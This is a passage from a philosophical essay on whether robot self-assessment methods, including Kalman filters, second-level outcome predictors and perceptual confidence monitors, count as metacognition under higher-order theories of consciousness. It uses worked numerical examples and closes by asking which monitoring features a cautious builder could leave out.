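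The engineers' vocabulary does not weaken this argument. Israelsen and Ahmed write of a robot's "self-trust", Israelsen and colleagues call their scores "metacognitive", and Cao and colleagues define proficiency self-assessment as "awareness" of how well the robot's algorithms suit its surroundings, hardware and task. *Awareness in robotics* (2024), an overview of projects in a European Innovation Council programme, describes one project, on tool-making robots, in terms that link self-confidence to uncertainty about the cognitive process that drives a task. These terms show how engineers think about their systems, but renaming self-trust "planning margin" would not change any of the calculations.

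The phrase "second-order uncertainty" can be misleading in a similar way. Israelsen and colleagues see a parallel between FaMSeC and models of human confidence because both involve reasoning about "uncertainty in uncertainties". But if a gambler is unsure whether a coin lands heads 40 or 60 per cent of the time, his uncertainty is about a property of the coin. Likewise, a truck's software can represent uncertainty about the truck's chance of arriving without representing any of its own beliefs.

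Some abilities are abilities to perceive, which is a difficulty for this position. "I hear badly in static" is about an ability, but a listener who combines it with "There is a lot of static now" can conclude "I am not hearing this tone reliably", which is about a current perception. A robot could make the same inference from a light sensor reading and a record in a file that its camera works badly in dim light. The argument about abilities therefore applies to solver quality and most self-descriptions, but not to systems that assess their current perceptions.

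### Self-monitoring in a thin sense

The map-consistency checker, PaRCE and the second-level assessment evaluate current internal states. They are state-directed in a thin sense, because this requires no concept of a mind or a self. Proust's account of animals allows for this kind of monitoring.

Recent papers on machine awareness disagree about how close such monitoring comes to awareness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* says that engineers who build AI systems that audit their own internal states to explain their workings are effectively building a higher-order thought mechanism. *Towards Conscious Service Robots* (2025) includes confidence and error detection under one of its two senses of consciousness, the ability to represent oneself. *AI Awareness* (2025) is more demanding. It describes an autonomous vehicle with a subsystem that supervises its operation and reports errors, and calls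 this monitoring "passive and reactive" unless the vehicle also has agency or some mechanism for self-reflection.

A Kalman filter shows why the thin sense is probably not enough. Robots use this standard algorithm to combine a prediction with a new sensor reading. Both *Towards Conscious Service Robots* and Israelsen and Ahmed compare it with self-assessment. In the simplest case, the filter has an estimate $\hat{x}$ of the truck's position, a variance $P$ for the error in that estimate, and a variance $R$ for the error in the sensor reading $y$. The new estimate is

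$$\hat{x}_{\text{new}} = \hat{x} + \frac{P}{P+R}\,(y - \hat{x})$$

Suppose the filter predicts that the truck is at 10 km and the sensor reads 8 km. If $P$ is 4 and $R$ is 1, the filter gives most of the weight to the sensor reading, and the new estimate is 8.4 km. Swapping the two values gives most of the weight to the prediction, and the new estimate is 9.6 km.

Unlike the estimates in the table, the filter uses its assessment of its own belief to weight each new perception. If that were enough for consciousness, many ordinary navigation systems would be conscious. A higher-order theorist can reasonably say that the filter lacks most of what the theory requires, such as a general system for forming beliefs and choosing actions.

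Treating the variances as self-monitoring is also a problem because, in the standard linear filter, they come from the designer's assumptions about noise and not from the sensor readings. If the sensor broke and returned random numbers, both variances would stay the same until an engineer or another program changed them. Israelsen and Ahmed write that a filter can be trusted to "know" (their quotation marks) its errors only if it is correctly tuned.

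### Is the second level just another predictor?

The second-level assessment is a stronger example because it learns from cases in which AAT was right or wrong. A sceptic can still object that it only predicts how the run will end. If AAT has predicted success, its prediction is correct if and only if the robot succeeds, so the probability that the prediction is correct equals the probability of success. The second level then seems to add only a more accurate forecast.

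But the second level receives AAT's degree of certainty, not its verdict on whether the robot will succeed, and the other three inputs reveal that verdict only indirectly, if at all. The second level can therefore return 0.9 whether the robot is about to succeed or fail. Forecasting the outcome from this figure also requires AAT's verdict, so it makes sense to say that the figure is about AAT's prediction.

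The missing verdict also shows that the second level represents only the probability that the current prediction is correct, not what that prediction is. By contrast, a person who thinks "I am seeing red" represents both that she is seeing something and what she is seeing. In Fleming's theory, too, the higher-order state is about a particular perceptual content.

The results partly support the sceptic. When Cao and colleagues used only the two inputs that measure task progress, the second level had an AUC of 0.881 on navigation and 0.857 on the Sawyer arm. When they used only the distance to similar past cases, the AUCs were 0.606 and 0.634. Much of the second level's success may therefore come from a task's outcome being easier to predict near the end. This evidence is not decisive, because one of the progress inputs includes AAT's own prediction of the final cost.

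Engineers could test whether the second level responds to the condition of AAT itself by keeping the checker readings from past trials but scrambling the scaling factors attached to them. AAT's predictions would become much worse, while the distance to similar cases and the percentage of the task completed would stay the same. AAT's certainty and its predicted cost would probably change, so the result is hard to guess. If the second level's confidence stayed the same, it would be based on signs that usually accompany a correct prediction and would not reflect the damage to AAT. Cao and colleagues did not run a test of this kind.

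Even that result would not prove that the second level lacks metacognition in Proust's sense. A monkey's feeling of ease is also only a sign that usually accompanies correct answers, and it can mislead the monkey. Calling the second level a trained predictor is therefore accurate but a weak objection. What it predicts and how the robot uses the prediction matter more.

The second level falls short of Lau's theory on both points, because it assesses a forecast about a task instead of a perception, and its output does not change what the robot believes. PaRCE and the map-consistency checker do assess current perceptions, but they do not change the robot's beliefs either. None of the three has a thought about itself as being in a particular state, so they fall even further short of Rosenthal's theory.

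Disabling these monitors, as in the test from *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, would not show what they represent. AAT and the second-level assessment would pass easily, because engineers could switch them off without affecting the robot's driving. But outcome assessment would pass for the same reason, even though it is about the delivery.

A robot with a learned world model would be a better candidate for the kind of monitor Lau describes. It has both sensed states and imagined states, which come from its simulations. In a conventional program, the imagined states stay inside the forecasting routine, so the program doesn't need to distinguish them from the sensed ones. The robot would come much closer to perceptual reality monitoring if both kinds of state fed into one system and a learned monitor had to tell them apart before the robot formed beliefs.

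### What a cautious builder could leave out

Some builders may want the benefits of self-assessment without the features that higher-order theories associate with consciousness. Most of the demonstrated benefits do not require state-directed estimates. A supervisor can use outcome assessment and solver quality to decide which deliveries to approve. A planner can use descriptions of several robots to divide up a task, and a model of the robot's body can help identify a broken motor.

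A robot can also use confidence to guide its actions without monitoring its perceptions. *Confidence-Aware Decision-Making and Control for Tool Selection* (Anil Meera and Lanillos, 2024) simulates a robot that has to choose the best arm for a control task. The robot weighs expected performance, the effort required and its "control confidence". Including confidence improved its performance and reliability when unmodeled outside forces disturbed the arm. The paper describes this as self-reflection, but the estimate appears to be about how well the robot can control a particular arm, which makes it ability-directed.

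The clearest benefit from a state-directed estimate comes from the image classifiers at HRL Laboratories, where better estimates of whether a label was right reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. But a person received these estimates and could correct the label, so the classifier did not have to revise its own perception.

*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of metacognitive AI, cites a result by Shakarian and colleagues showing that automatic revision can make a system perform worse overall, even if it detects its errors accurately, when it cannot find good replacements. Suppose a robot labels 100 objects and gets 80 right. Its error detector flags 15 of the 20 wrong labels and 5 of the 80 right ones, so it judges 90 labels correctly. The robot then replaces all 20 flagged labels with its second choice, which is right for only 4 of the 15 objects it had mislabelled. It has lost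 5 correct labels and gained 4, so its accuracy falls from 80 to 79 per cent. If a person instead relabels the 20 flagged objects correctly, accuracy rises to 95 per cent.

A cautious builder could therefore use a perceptual monitor to alert a person or stop the robot without connecting it to the system that forms the robot's beliefs. Such a robot might meet Butlin and colleagues' indicator for a metacognitive monitor, but not the one that requires the agent to revise its beliefs to fit the monitor's output. Moving the monitor to another computer would make no difference by itself, because a monitor that changed the robot's beliefs over a radio link would play the same role as one on board.

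The builder could not remove every thin form of self-monitoring, because robots need something like a Kalman filter to work out where they are. Leaving out the connection between a monitor and the robot's beliefs would also address only higher-order theories of consciousness, since other theories emphasise different features.

The restriction would cause few problems on a robot that can stop safely and has a supervisor who answers quickly. It would cause more on a fixed-wing aircraft in flight or a driverless taxi during a citywide power cut. If the camera becomes unreliable in these conditions, the software may have to decide on its own which perceptions to discount. Studies of robot self-assessment do not yet show how much a general monitor would help, compared with simple rules such as switching to another sensor.
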